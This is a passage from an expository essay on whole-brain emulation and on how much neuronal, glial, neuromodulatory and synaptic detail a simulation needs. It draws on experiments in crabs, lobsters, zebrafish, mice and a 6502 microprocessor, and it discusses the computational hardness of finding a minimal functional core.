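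Beniaguev and his colleagues then removed the NMDA receptors from the simulated cell and adjusted its input so that it fired as often as before. A network with a single hidden layer and 43 milliseconds of input now matched the cell equally well. This smaller network gave almost no weight to synapses at the far end of the tree, so those synapses seem to need NMDA receptors to influence the cell. The shape of the tree matters too, since the cell became easier to imitate when they confined the synapses to a smaller part of it.

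Many people took the result as evidence that a single neuron is a powerful computer, and that a simulated brain made of point neurons would miss most of what neurons do. But the result also shows that an ordinary program can replace thousands of coupled equations and run several orders of magnitude faster. In the preprint of the same title, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) call the network's size an upper bound on the neuron's complexity, because their training might have missed a smaller network that worked as well.

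*The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) describes such a network. Its model neuron has a set of memory variables, each of which fades at its own rate, and a small network that updates them. It reached the same accuracy as the earlier network with about 53,000 adjustable numbers instead of some 10 million. A version that first added up the inputs along each stretch of dendrite needed only about 8,000. So a modeller can apparently just add the inputs along a short stretch, provided that the stretches then interact in a more complicated way.

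Accurate predictions required between 10 and 20 memory variables. So s for this neuron is a list of perhaps 15 numbers plus the recent activity of its synapses, compared with a single number for a basic point neuron. The detail in the dendrites therefore matters, but most of it can be summarised.

It is less clear how accurate the summary has to be. Because silent milliseconds greatly outnumber spikes, a network can score 99.1 per cent and still predict many spikes that don't occur. At a false-alarm rate of 0.2 per cent, which Beniaguev and his colleagues used in their test of the integrate-and-fire neuron, the network would predict about two false spikes for each real one in a cell that fires once a second. Some of these would be real spikes predicted a millisecond early or late. But in a brain, each false spike would reach thousands of other neurons. Nobody has shown that a large network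 of such stand-ins behaves like a network of the detailed cells.

The network was also trained to imitate a simulated neuron rather than a living one, so it would miss anything important that the simulation left out. Training a network directly on a real neuron would be difficult, because experimenters would have to know when each of the neuron's thousands of synapses received a spike. Imitating human neurons may also require larger networks. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (2025) reports that networks of a given size imitate human cells less accurately than rat cells, because human cells have larger dendritic trees and NMDA receptors that respond more steeply.

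Simulating some of what dendrites do may not require separate compartments. Beniaguev's doctoral thesis, *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (2023), describes an integrate-and-fire neuron with two additions. Each incoming axon makes several contacts with the neuron, and each contact has its own delay and smoothing, as if it lay at a different distance along a dendrite. With a simple learning rule, this neuron can learn to fire at precise times in response to particular patterns of spikes.

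### Two versions of the mouse visual cortex

Even if single neurons are complicated, a circuit may not need them to be. In a 2020 paper, Yazan Billeh and colleagues at the Allen Institute addressed this question with a model of the mouse's primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes. They ran the model with two kinds of neuron. Both kinds were fitted to the same recordings from single cells, according to *Systematic integration of experimental data in biologically realistic models* (Billeh, Cai and colleagues, 2019), an earlier summary of the work.

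Both versions had about 230,000 neurons and the same connections. In the detailed version, about 50,000 neurons at the centre were multicompartment models, surrounded by a ring of simple point neurons. The other version used only point neurons. Billeh and his colleagues tested each version with stripes moving in eight directions, then compared its firing rates, and how strongly its neurons preferred one direction, with recordings from mice. *Brain Modeling ToolKit*, which describes the software, notes that the recordings could not distinguish two of the inhibitory classes, so nobody could check those classes against real cells.

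The 2020 paper concluded that the two versions had similar distributions of firing rates. This supports using point neurons to study how active each class of cell is, but it is weaker support for using them to simulate a whole brain. Billeh and his colleagues had tuned the connection strengths to match experimental data, and such tuning can compensate for faults in the neuron models. Two networks can also have the same average rates while individual cells fire at quite different times.

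The detailed neurons also left out an important feature, the active responses of dendrites. *Uncovering circuit mechanisms of current sinks and sources with biophysical simulations*, which uses a model with the same numbers of neurons, describes their dendrites as passive and places all their Hodgkin–Huxley ion channels in the cell body. The comparison therefore tested whether the shape of the dendrites matters, but revealed little about whether their active responses do. It did not put cells like Beniaguev's into a circuit and then simplify them.

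The multicompartment model can reproduce at least one measurement that the point-neuron model can't. When current enters a neuron at one depth in the cortex and leaves at another, it changes the voltage in the surrounding tissue, which electrodes can record. *Uncovering circuit mechanisms* uses the multicompartment model to explain such recordings. A point neuron has no length, so current can't enter and leave it at different places. If the brain's electric field also influences firing, as some critics of emulation believe, a point-neuron model would have to calculate the field separately.

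For now, modellers often choose the simpler cells. *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit* (2026) describes a newer model of the same area, built entirely from point neurons, with 201 versions across 19 cell types. The modellers kept a version only if it explained at least 70 per cent of the variance in a real cell's response to a current they had not used for fitting. These versions preserve much of the variety among cells without reproducing their shapes.

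Research on the retina also supports starting with simple models. *The Standard Model of the Retina* (2025) argues that point neurons explain most of what researchers want to understand about the retina, including much of how some cells detect the direction of movement. These cells receive inhibition from neighbours on only one side of their dendrites, so an object coming from that side triggers the inhibition before it can excite them. A lopsided circuit of point neurons produces the same effect. Yet some retinal neurons process signals separately in different branches. A modeller could represent each such branch as a separate point neuron, but the result would effectively be a multicompartment model.

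*How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) generalises from successes of this kind to argue that, once a system is a neural network, few further biological details determine which algorithm works best for a given task, although this is unlikely to be true everywhere. If so, engineers looking for the brain's algorithms can ignore much of the biological detail, but someone copying a particular brain would need to keep more of it.

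### Chemicals that change what a circuit does

In his thesis, Beniaguev also gives a reason to expect that compact models can stand in for neurons, though he admits it rests partly on hunches. Engineers divide a machine into parts with fixed interfaces so that they can improve one part without redesigning the rest. He suspects that evolution favoured the same arrangement, and treats the spike as a standard interface between neurons. Neuromodulators complicate this account because they bypass that interface.

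The clearest demonstration comes from a cluster of about 30 neurons that controls the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. Biologists worked out most of its connections decades ago, and it keeps producing its rhythms in a dish. A fast rhythm, repeating about once a second, pumps and filters food, and a slower one moves the teeth inside the stomach. The neuroscientist Eve Marder and others found that the fast rhythm slows or stops when they cut off the neuromodulators that a nerve delivers from elsewhere in the nervous system. When they add particular neuromodulators to the dish, rhythms return, but their speed and the neurons' firing order depend on which chemical they add.

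Individual neurons can even switch from one circuit to another. Meyrand, Simmers and Moulins (1991), in *Construction of a pattern-generating circuit with neurons of different networks*, studied a pair of usually quiet neurons in the lobster. When these become active, they break up the existing rhythms and recruit neurons from several circuits into a new one, which seems to produce swallowing. A wiring diagram would show all the connections that make this possible, but not which circuit was operating at a given moment.

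The two neurons A and B described earlier, which inhibit each other, show how little a model may need to add. When their gain was 0.5 they settled into balance, and when it was 2 they became a switch. Let M be the level of a neuromodulator, from 0 to 1, and let the gain be

g = 0.5 + 1.5M

The pair becomes a switch when M rises above one third, because g then exceeds 1. A model without M could produce only one kind of behaviour. Adding M takes one extra number and a rule for how it rises and falls, and the model doesn't need to track any molecules.

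Experiments on the crab suggest that summaries of this kind can work in real neurons. In *Multiple peptides converge to activate the same voltage-dependent current in a central pattern-generating neuron*, Swensen and Marder (2000) found that several neuromodulators act on one cell through the same electrical current, so a model could represent each of them by how strongly it turns on that current. But Swensen and Marder (2001) found that these chemicals still produce different rhythms, because different neurons have receptors for different ones. The model therefore also needs to include which receptors each type of cell has. Neither the wiring nor a recording of the circuit in one chemical state would provide that information.

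Filling in that table for a whole brain would be a very large task. Zanichelli and colleagues note that hundreds of neuromodulatory signals exist in the five species they reviewed, and researchers have light-emitting sensors for only a small fraction of them. In the worm experiments described earlier, some chemical signals also travel between particular neurons almost as fast as signals at synapses, so a single, slowly changing concentration for the whole brain would not capture them.

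### Glia and giving up

Most brain models leave out glia, an omission that long seemed reasonable because glia don't fire spikes. *Glia Accumulate Evidence that Actions Are Futile and Suppress Unsuccessful Behavior* (Mu, Bennett and colleagues, 2019) found that the decision to give up on an action that isn't working depends on them.

Experimenters held larval zebrafish still in front of a screen and recorded the signals the fish sent to their swimming muscles. Normally the picture moved as if the fish were swimming forwards. When the experimenters froze the picture, swimming seemed to achieve nothing, and after tens of seconds the fish stopped trying for a while. Neurons that release noradrenaline, a neuromodulator involved in alertness, responded to each failed attempt. As the failures accumulated, calcium built up in astrocytes, a type of glial cell. Activating the astrocytes artificially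 made the fish stop swimming, and destroying some of them made the fish less likely to give up.

So a copy of a fish brain that omitted astrocytes and everything they do would probably keep swimming. That doesn't mean it needs thousands of detailed astrocytes. A modeller might represent the whole population by one number, G, which counts recent failures and slowly forgets them:

dG/dt = f − G/τ

Here f is the number of failed swims per second and τ is how long the memory of them lasts. For illustration, suppose τ is 30 seconds, the fish fails once a second, and it gives up when G reaches 18. G then follows 30 × (1 − e^(−t/30)) and reaches 18 after about 27 seconds. If the fish fails only once every two seconds, G levels off at 15 and the fish never gives up. The equation has the same form as the one for a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, but with a time constant more than a thousand times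 as long.

Three papers published together in *Science* in May 2025 show more of the mechanism. In *Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling*, Chen, Duque and colleagues traced the next steps in zebrafish. Noradrenaline (the "norepinephrine" of the title) first makes the fish swim harder. It also makes the astrocytes release ATP, which turns into adenosine outside the cells. Adenosine, which also makes a tired brain sleepy, then acts on neurons in the hindbrain to suppress swimming. The fish's decision to stop takes less than a minute.

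Lefton, Wu and colleagues found a similar pathway in mouse brain tissue (*Norepinephrine signals through astrocytes to modulate synapses*). Noradrenaline no longer weakened synapses when the experimenters removed its receptors from the astrocytes alone, or silenced the astrocytes in other ways. Removing the receptors from neurons made no difference, although neuroscientists had generally assumed that noradrenaline weakens these synapses by acting on neurons.

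A program that left out astrocytes and had noradrenaline weaken synapses directly, after a delay, would have the wrong mechanism but still reproduce much of what Lefton and colleagues measured. It would go wrong where astrocytes did something else with the signal. Guttenplan, Maxwell and colleagues report such a case in fruit flies in *GPCR signaling gates astrocyte responsiveness to neurotransmitters and control of neuronal activity*. Fly astrocytes ignore some neurotransmitters, including dopamine, until a chemical related to noradrenaline makes them responsive. A single number for noradrenaline's effect on synapses would not capture this, so the model would also need at least one variable for how responsive the astrocytes are.

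The three papers strengthen the case for including astrocytes in a brain model, but none found that the position of individual molecules matters. In each animal, a few slowly changing quantities per region might be enough to represent the astrocytes. Nobody has tested this yet, and astrocytes may behave differently in different regions.

### Learning over seconds and days

A simulated brain needs rules for changing its synapses to form lasting memories, but it may not need them to simulate a few seconds of activity. The fly models described earlier kept every connection fixed and still predicted what living flies would do over that time. Over days, a brain also adjusts its neurons to keep them from becoming too active or falling silent.

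Including the wrong rules could be worse than including none. Suppose an error makes the excitatory synapses strengthen by 0.1 per cent a minute. No practical test would detect the change after one minute, but after a day (1,440 minutes) the synapses would be 1.001^1440, or about 4.2, times as strong as they should be, and the network would probably have become uncontrollably active. A real brain has processes that counteract such drift, and the simulation would need them too.

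Under the best-known learning rule, the synapse from one neuron to another grows stronger if the first fires a few milliseconds before the second, and weakens if it fires just after. A modeller can describe this with about four numbers, two for the size of the changes and two for how quickly the effect fades as the spikes move further apart. But some learning doesn't work this way. In *Behavioral time scale synaptic plasticity underlies CA1 place fields* (2017), Bittner, Milstein and colleagues studied neurons in the mouse hippocampus that become active at one place on a track. They found that a single long-lasting voltage rise in a neuron's dendrites could strengthen synapses active seconds before or after it, so the neuron could learn its place in one run.

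Dendrites may therefore matter more for learning than for determining when a neuron fires. *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites* (Guerguiev, Lillicrap and Richards, 2017) illustrated this with a simulated network whose neurons received sensory signals in one compartment and feedback from higher layers in another. This separation let the neurons use the feedback to adjust their synapses without mixing it with the sensory signals. Several layers of these neurons learned together and sorted images better than a single layer did. A point neuron that matched these cells' spikes perfectly might still fail to learn as they do.

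Beniaguev's stand-in has a related limitation, because he and his colleagues trained it on a cell whose properties never changed. They suggest that, in a network that learns, only the input layer should change, since it corresponds to the synapses, while the deeper layers, which represent how the dendrites work, would stay fixed. If learning also changes the dendrites themselves, as some experiments suggest, the deeper layers would have to change too, and nobody knows what rule they would follow.

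Zanichelli and colleagues grade a model's learning by whether it lasts for seconds, days or years. They grade its mechanisms on a separate scale, from fixed connections through short-term changes and timing rules to the growth and pruning of connections. For AGI, learning that lasts for days is probably essential, because a worker who never remembered yesterday could do few human jobs. Learning that lasts for years may matter less, at least for showing that the approach works.

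### Where memories are kept

A copy of an adult's brain would also need the memories and skills the adult already has. In the survey by Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues mentioned earlier, about 70 per cent of the neuroscientists agreed that connections and their strengths, rather than molecular details, mainly maintain long-term memories.

Nabavi, Fox and colleagues provided some of the strongest evidence for the majority view in *Engineering a memory with LTD and LTP* (2014). They taught rats to fear the stimulation of a particular set of axons by pairing it with a shock. They then weakened the synapses from those axons with one pattern of light pulses, and the rats stopped showing fear. They strengthened the synapses with another pattern, and the fear returned. The synapses clearly affected whether the rats could use the memory, but weakening them didn't destroy it permanently,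 so some trace of it may have survived elsewhere.

In *Engram cells retain memory under retrograde amnesia* (2015), Ryan, Roy and colleagues gave mice a shock in a distinctive box and labelled the neurons that were active at the time. A drug that blocks protein production then prevented the mice from remembering the box the next day, and the labelled neurons lost the synaptic strength they had gained. Yet when the researchers activated those neurons with light, the mice froze in fear. The neurons had kept an unusually large number of connections with one another, so a connectome might preserve this kind of memory even if it recorded connection strengths poorly.

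A minority of researchers look for memory inside the cell. In *RNA from trained Aplysia can induce an epigenetic engram for long-term sensitization in untrained Aplysia* (2018), Bédécarrats, Chen and colleagues gave electric shocks to sea slugs, which afterwards withdrew for longer when touched. They then injected RNA, the molecule that carries copies of genetic instructions, from these slugs into others that had never been shocked. The second group also withdrew for longer. The effect depended on chemical changes to the slugs' DNA, which can turn genes on or off for a long time.

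The experiment shows that molecules can transfer a general jumpiness, but not that they can store a face or the meaning of a word. The RNA may simply have made certain neurons easier to excite, which a modeller could represent with one number per cell. In *Memory trace and timing mechanism localized to cerebellar Purkinje cells* (2014), Johansson, Jirenhed and colleagues found that single neurons could learn something more specific. By directly stimulating the inputs of these neurons in ferrets, they taught the cells to pause their firing after a particular delay. Because the experimenters controlled the input, the delay could not have come from a pattern of activity in other neurons, so the timing seems to have come from inside the cell.

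If the minority is right, a copy may still need only a short summary of each neuron. A learned delay can be stored as one number, and ten such numbers for each of 86 billion neurons would add only 3.4 terabytes to the model at four bytes a number. The numbers would be hard to read from a brain, because an electron microscope shows synapses but not which genes a cell has switched off. Someone scanning the brain would have to identify and measure the right molecules in every cell. Without those measurements, the copy might lack much of what the person had learned, even though it would have the mechanisms for learning.

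### The plan to settle it in small animals

Jeffrey Brown, who works on automated brain mapping at MIT, told the McGovern Institute that researchers don't agree on what would count as "good enough". Some think recordings of activity are sufficient, while others insist on accurate biophysics. Zanichelli and colleagues propose a "detail-first" strategy, in which researchers would collect far more detail than they expect to need from the worm, the larval zebrafish and the fruit fly, and use it to discover what they can leave out.

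A laboratory would record and map the same animal, activate or silence chosen neurons to measure each one's effects, and label important molecules, such as receptors and ion channels. Modellers would build versions with more or less of this detail and test which ones still predicted recordings not used to fit them. For example, they could include a slow variable for astrocytes in one zebrafish model, leave it out of another, and compare how long each kept swimming without making progress.

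Davy Deng thinks the worm hasn't been emulated because its wiring diagram is too limited. He has a similar plan for the worm alone, and wants to add the chemical signature of each connection and images of the whole worm's activity while it behaves. The worm has the fewest neurons of the three species, but biologists can record more of the brain at once in the zebrafish than in any other animal, and they have complete, proofread wiring diagrams for the fly.

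If the strategy works, researchers could also learn how to predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure and molecules. Any plan to emulate a mammal without complete recordings depends on such predictions. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend developing cheaper mapping for mammals at the same time, and suggest that specialised organisations with long-term funding may be better suited to the work than ordinary university laboratories.

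Small animals can test some details better than others. The zebrafish is well suited to studying astrocytes and noradrenaline, because one of its known behaviours depends on both. Learning over days will be harder to study, because recordings in every species are still shorter than the animal's lifespan by a factor of at least 100 to 1,000. None of the three animals has a layer 5 pyramidal cell, so even a perfect emulation of a fly would not show whether a human cortex can be simulated with point neurons or needs something closer to the 15-variable model that Spieler and colleagues used to imitate a rat's layer 5 pyramidal cell.

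## Whether experiments can identify the parts that matter

Under the detail-first plan, researchers try to find out which details a model can do without. To do this, they need to state exactly what they are looking for.

### The separation problem

Let P be all the parts and processes in a very detailed model of a brain. A modeller keeps a subset of them, K, and replaces everything else with simple stand-ins, such as constants or short equations. The modeller then puts the reduced model through a set of tests, T. Write E(K, t) for its error on test t, and ε (epsilon) for the largest error the modeller will accept. The task is to find

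the smallest K in P such that E(K, t) ≤ ε for every t in T

Any K that meets this description is a functional core, but only relative to those tests, that limit and those stand-ins.

The choice of stand-in matters because deleting a part tests something different from holding it steady. Deleting a neuron that usually fires about 20 times a second shows whether other cells need its output at all, while replacing it with a constant 20 spikes a second shows whether they need the changes in its output. A modeller could probably hold many neuromodulators at a constant level for a few seconds without much harm, but cutting them off can stop the rhythm in a crab's stomach.

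An invented example illustrates the tests' effect and their limit. Part A can supply up to 10 units of a signal, and part B up to 8. Together they supply whatever a task needs, up to 18 units. If one is missing, the other supplies as much of what the task needs as it can.

| Signal the task needs | Shortfall without A | Shortfall without B | Smallest core if ε is 10% | Smallest core if ε is 25% |
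|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 units | 0% | 0% | A or B | A or B |
| 10 units | 20% | 0% | A | A or B |
| 16 units | 50% | 37.5% | A and B | A and B |

The answer depends on the difficulty of the task and the strictness of the limit, even though A and B are the same in every row. When the task needs 8 units, two cores are equally small, and neither is the real one.

Someone who wants AGI would choose intellectual tasks as the tests, and might accept errors as large as the difference between two competent people. Copying a particular person would also require tests of that person's memories and habits, and probably a larger core.

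The 8-unit task also shows how the most common kind of experiment, removing one part at a time, can mislead. An experimenter who removes only A or only B sees no change and may conclude that neither part matters, even though removing both makes the system fail.

An experimenter has to test 190 pairs to find such backups among 20 candidate mechanisms. Three mechanisms might also back one another up, which adds 1,140 groups of three, and there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations in all. At one experiment a day, testing the pairs would take about six months, and testing every combination would take about 2,870 years.

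### A processor with a perfect map

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried neuroscientists' methods on a system that engineers already understand. They chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in almost identical form, in an Atari games console. Others had photographed the chip, traced its wiring and written a program that simulates the state of every transistor. Jonas and Kording therefore had the equivalent of a complete connectome and a complete recording of neural activity. They used three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, in place of an animal's behaviour.

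They forced each of 3,510 transistors in turn to stay on, and checked whether each game got as far as drawing its first frame. With 1,560 of the transistors, none of the games did. Another 200 transistors stopped two games and 186 stopped only one, while 1,565 made no difference. (The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

No transistor on the chip is specialised for any game, though an experimenter who knew nothing about computers might conclude that some are specific to *Donkey Kong*. The transistors form simple circuits, such as adders, that any program can use, and the three games presumably use different circuits before the first frame. A transistor that only *Pitfall* needed among these three might be vital to a fourth game.

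Recording from the chip was just as misleading. Some transistors switched on more often after pixels of a particular brightness, as if they were tuned to it, but the five that Jonas and Kording displayed had no direct role in setting the brightness. When they averaged the switching over areas of the chip, they found rhythms much like those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the computation. Using a statistical method for tracing influence between areas, they correctly found that one set of storage circuits affects another, but in *Pitfall* they missed the influence in the opposite direction. Another method identified the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory, though neither finding explains how the chip computes.

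The removal experiment has further weaknesses as a search for a functional core. A transistor that is stuck on can disturb its neighbours, so some of the 1,560 may have stopped the games through interference rather than because their own function was missing. A transistor that matters only when the player scores a point would have seemed useless in such a short test. Jonas and Kording also disabled transistors one at a time, so the experiment does not show that the chip would work if all 1,565 whose removal was harmless were disabled together.

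People play these old games on emulators that carry out the processor's instructions without modeling any transistors. To write an emulator, a programmer has to know the level of description at which the transistors stop mattering. Disabling transistors one by one doesn't reveal that level, so even a perfect list of the vital ones would leave out the most useful simplification.

The results are less discouraging for people who only want to copy a brain. Enthusiasts simulated the chip from its wiring diagram and the behaviour of one kind of transistor, and the simulation ran the games. Jonas and Kording call the chip's connectome the crucial first step. They add that neurons are much more complex than transistors, and that nobody can yet measure how each neuron turns its inputs into outputs across a whole brain.

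Jonas and Kording see little reason to think the same methods would give more meaningful results on a brain than on the chip, though they agree that the two are built very differently. A brain is slower but does far more at once, a typical neuron has many more inputs than a transistor, and evolution doesn't work like a design team. But they argue that several of the differences should make the chip easier to study, since it has a single type of transistor and no randomness, and an experimenter can change anything in it.

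Their reply is convincing about rhythms and correlations, but less so about removing parts. A general-purpose processor gets its behaviour from a program in memory, so nobody should expect particular transistors to be responsible for a particular game. Jonas and Kording themselves say that a large mammal's brain is much more specialised. In the fly experiments described earlier, activating one type of neuron at a time revealed which types make the fly extend its proboscis. But brains have more backups than the chip and reorganise after damage, so a removal that has no effect is even harder to interpret. Jonas and Kording suggest that their removals would have been more informative if they had made the chip repeat one operation, such as an addition, but neuroscientists can rarely find a task that uses only one of the brain's operations.

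### Many settings, one rhythm

Even when a modeller knows which parts to include, there may be more than one right way to set them. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) studied this form of degeneracy in the fast rhythm of the lobster's stomach, in which three groups of neurons fire bursts in a fixed order.

Their model has one neuron for each group and seven inhibitory synapses. They used five versions of the first neuron, five of the second and six of the third, which makes 150 combinations. Four of the synapses had five possible strengths and three had six, ranging from zero to a level that almost completely controls the receiving cell. The number of possible circuits is therefore

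150 × 5⁴ × 6³ = 20,250,000

Prinz and colleagues simulated all of them, which took several months. About 20 per cent (4,047,375) produced bursts in the right order. The team then compared these rhythms with recordings from 99 lobsters on 15 measures, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. They kept a circuit only if every measure fell within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average. That left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2 per cent of the total.

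The successful circuits included all 150 combinations of neurons. Six of the seven synapses appeared at every strength tested, including zero, so for each of those six, some circuit produces a normal rhythm without it. The seventh was almost always weak, as it is in real lobsters. But almost 98 per cent of the circuits failed, so a modeller can vary one strength widely only if the others suit it.

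These results don't show how much real lobsters vary. In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Thomas Nowotny (the physicist who criticised the plan to simulate a brain on JUPITER) and Rabinovich questioned whether a database of models is an adequate way to find out if real circuits have such different settings. Development might use only a small part of the range that would work. Measurements do show some variation, however. Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (2002), in *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model*, recorded from the same identifiable neuron in 22 crabs and found that the strengths of three potassium currents each varied about three- or fourfold between crabs.

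Such a spread might mean that the exact strength of a current makes little difference, or that each crab's neuron has adjusted something else to compensate. Grashow, Brookings and Marder (2010), in *Compensation for Variable Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability by Circuit-Synaptic Interactions*, cite work suggesting that neurons adjust their ion channels and synapses to maintain a target level of activity. If so, a current could vary widely between animals and still be vital in each, and a modeller who omitted it because it varies would leave out something the brain needs.

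Stricter tests can expose differences that normal activity hides. Prinz and colleagues expected fewer of their circuits to pass if the circuits also had to respond properly to neuromodulators. *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability* describes how real circuits with nearly the same rhythm break down in different ways at extreme temperatures. According to *Degeneracy in neuronal bifurcation landscapes*, simulated neurons with different settings can produce similar activity until conditions outside the cell, such as potassium concentration, change.

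### Why an average neuron may not work

Modellers often measure a property in several animals and use the average. Golowasch and colleagues tested this practice on 2,000 simulated neurons, each with known, random amounts of five types of ion channel. In 164 of them, the neuron fired a single spike at the peak of each slow wave of voltage. But a neuron with the average channel amounts of those 164 fired three spikes per wave.

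These neurons need a high level of sodium conductance to start a second spike and a high level of one kind of potassium conductance to reset the voltage after the first. The single-spike neurons had too little of one or both. On a graph with one conductance on each axis, they form an L, and the average of points along both arms can fall in the empty space between them.

For example, one single-spike neuron had a sodium conductance of 400 and a potassium conductance of 20 (in millisiemens per square centimetre), and another had 50 and 100. A neuron halfway between them would have 225 and 60. Golowasch and colleagues show a neuron very close to that point, at 229 and 60, that fired more than one spike per wave, although some of its other channels also differed. They then picked 500 more neurons at random from within one standard deviation of the average, and only 28 per cent of these fired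 single spikes.

Averaging works in some cases. When Golowasch and colleagues averaged the neurons that fired two spikes per wave, the resulting neuron also fired two, and the same held for the neurons that fired more. But a modeller can't tell in advance which case applies if the measurements come from separate cells. A laboratory could measure sodium channels in one group of animals and potassium channels in another, get both averages exactly right, and build a neuron that behaves like none of the originals. Golowasch and colleagues therefore recommend measuring several properties in the same preparation. The newer model of the mouse visual cortex described earlier avoids the problem by including several versions of each cell type.

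### Living without a region

Because of abnormal development or surgery, some people lack much larger parts of the brain than any experimenter could remove. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, normally holds about 69 billion of the 86 billion neurons, yet a few people are born without one. They usually learn to walk and talk late, and most remain clumsy and have slurred speech. Many also have some difficulty with learning or planning. In 2014, doctors in China described a 24-year-old woman without a cerebellum who could not speak intelligibly until she was about six or walk on her own until she was seven. She had mild to moderate problems with movement, and was married with a daughter. Other people with the condition have much more serious disabilities.

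Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one hemisphere of the brain to stop severe epilepsy, usually in a child. Many of these children can later walk, hold conversations and attend school. They typically lose half their field of vision and fine control of one hand. Their intelligence ranges from normal to severely impaired, depending partly on the disease that caused the epilepsy. If surgeons remove the left hemisphere early enough, the right can take over much of language. Adults who lose the left hemisphere usually have severe and lasting trouble speaking.

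These cases suggest that general intelligence may need far fewer than 86 billion neurons, but they don't show that a modeller could delete the cerebellum from a copy of an adult's brain. The brain of a person born without a cerebellum developed without one, whereas the rest of a typical adult's brain has worked with one for decades, so deleting it from the copy would be more like a sudden injury. The evidence is more relevant to a generic copy that starts with an infant's brain and has to learn everything.

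Survival also doesn't show that the missing part had no function. People can live with one kidney, but both kidneys filter the blood, and losing both is fatal without treatment. Each hemisphere may similarly be able to take over some of the other's functions, so the smallest core for some abilities might lie on either side of the brain. A part may also do something that the tests didn't measure. For example, testing whether a patient can hold a conversation doesn't show whether the patient could have learned the violin.

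Other lesions cause a clear loss, but even these rarely reveal what the damaged region does. In 2010 the cognitive scientist Michael Anderson gathered evidence for what he called neural reuse, in which circuits that originally served one purpose acquire others, often without losing the first. Broca's area, which neurologists have associated with speech since the nineteenth century, is also active when people prepare movements or recognise other people's actions. If damage to the area impairs speech, speech depends on it, but the area may perform a more basic operation that many abilities use, just as many games use a processor's adder.

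A modeller therefore can't safely leave out a region just because its best-known function seems unnecessary for AGI. Proposals to build only a neocortex take this risk by leaving out the older structures beneath it. The same problem arises at a smaller scale with the molecules Cao describes, which have several functions. Reuse is less of a problem for Yamakawa's plan, which allows several functional diagrams for the same anatomical circuit.

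### Removing several parts together

Experimenters can find parts that back each other up by disabling them in combination. Geneticists have done this with millions of pairs of genes in yeast and found many pairs where the cell survives the loss of either gene but not of both. In a brain, experimenters can make two groups of neurons sensitive to light, then use light to silence each group separately and both together.

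Changing many settings at once can also show which kinds of detail a circuit is most sensitive to. In *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025) built 100 versions of the three-neuron stomach circuit, each with different settings but a similar rhythm. They changed the strengths of either all 27 currents within the neurons or all 7 synapses by random amounts up to a chosen limit. For each limit, they tried 1,000 sets of changes and counted how many preserved the rhythm.

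The versions differed in how much change they could withstand, but all of them withstood changes to their synapses better than changes to their ion channels. The channel test altered 27 numbers and the synapse test only 7, so the comparison doesn't show that a typical channel matters more than a typical synapse. It does show that someone modelling this circuit from a connectome, who would know the synapses well but have to guess the channels, would probably get the rhythm wrong.

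Some of what matters may be a relationship between parts rather than any single part. In the point neuron described earlier, for example, resistance and current together set the level at which the voltage settles. *Optimization and variability can coexist* (2025) examined a model of the same stomach circuit in which 20 numbers describe the ion channels. The model's rhythm was extremely sensitive to some combinations of these numbers and barely sensitive to others, with every degree of sensitivity in between. A modeller would have to preserve the combinations that strongly affect the rhythm, but could be much less accurate about the rest. An experiment that changed one number at a time could easily miss this pattern.

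With 20 candidate mechanisms, an experimenter can often avoid testing all 1,048,576 combinations by removing mechanisms one at a time, restoring each only if the brain fails its tests without it. After 20 trials, removing any remaining mechanism would make the brain fail, provided that adding parts to a working system never breaks it.

The set that remains may still be larger than necessary. Suppose a function needs either A alone or D and E together. If the experimenter removes A first, D and E both have to stay, even though A alone would have been enough. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which deals with circuits inside artificial neural networks, offers a way to look for the smaller set. It starts from groups of parts whose disruption makes the function fail, which here are A with D, and A with E. A working circuit must contain at least one member of every such group, and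 A is the only single part that belongs to both. The paper proves that the smallest set with a member in every group is always a smallest working circuit, again provided that adding parts never causes a failure.

Brains probably violate that condition quite often. Removing some excitatory neurons may silence a circuit, and removing some inhibitory neurons as well may revive it. In the fly model described earlier, silencing three inhibitory neurons let a group of touch-sensitive neurons activate a cell they normally could not. An experimenter who removes parts one by one may therefore stop too early and keep a part that could have been removed together with another.

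No known method finds the smallest core quickly in every case, even with a complete description of the circuit. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) proves that finding the smallest set of neurons that can produce a behaviour when all the others are silent is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. It proves the same of finding every neuron that the behaviour requires. The proof applies even to simple threshold neurons with few connections each. Just simulating such a circuit can be this hard, because n on-or-off neurons have 2ⁿ possible joint states, and the circuit may pass through a huge number of them before the outcome is clear. A brain doesn't have time to do that during a behaviour that lasts a few seconds.

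A similar limit applies to cutting down an artificial network. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) proves that finding the exact minimum number of neurons for a common type of small network is NP-hard, even with one input and one output. NP-hard means no known method is fast in every case. Both proofs concern the worst case, though, and an ordinary brain circuit may be much easier. A modeller can also use a core that is small enough to run, without proving that it is the smallest.

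### Using an emulation to find the core

One response to these difficulties is to build an accurate emulation first and then use it to find the parts that matter. A modeller can return an emulation to exactly the same state before each test, whereas an animal remembers the last experiment and may not recover from it. The modeller can also remove things that no surgeon could, such as one receptor's effect on one type of cell, and can replace a part with any substitute.

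Computing time would limit the tests but not rule them out. The detailed simulation of a mouse cortex on the Fugaku supercomputer took up to 32 seconds for each second of activity. At that speed, a one-minute test would take 32 minutes. Removing 20 mechanisms one at a time would take about 11 hours, but testing every combination would take about 64 years.

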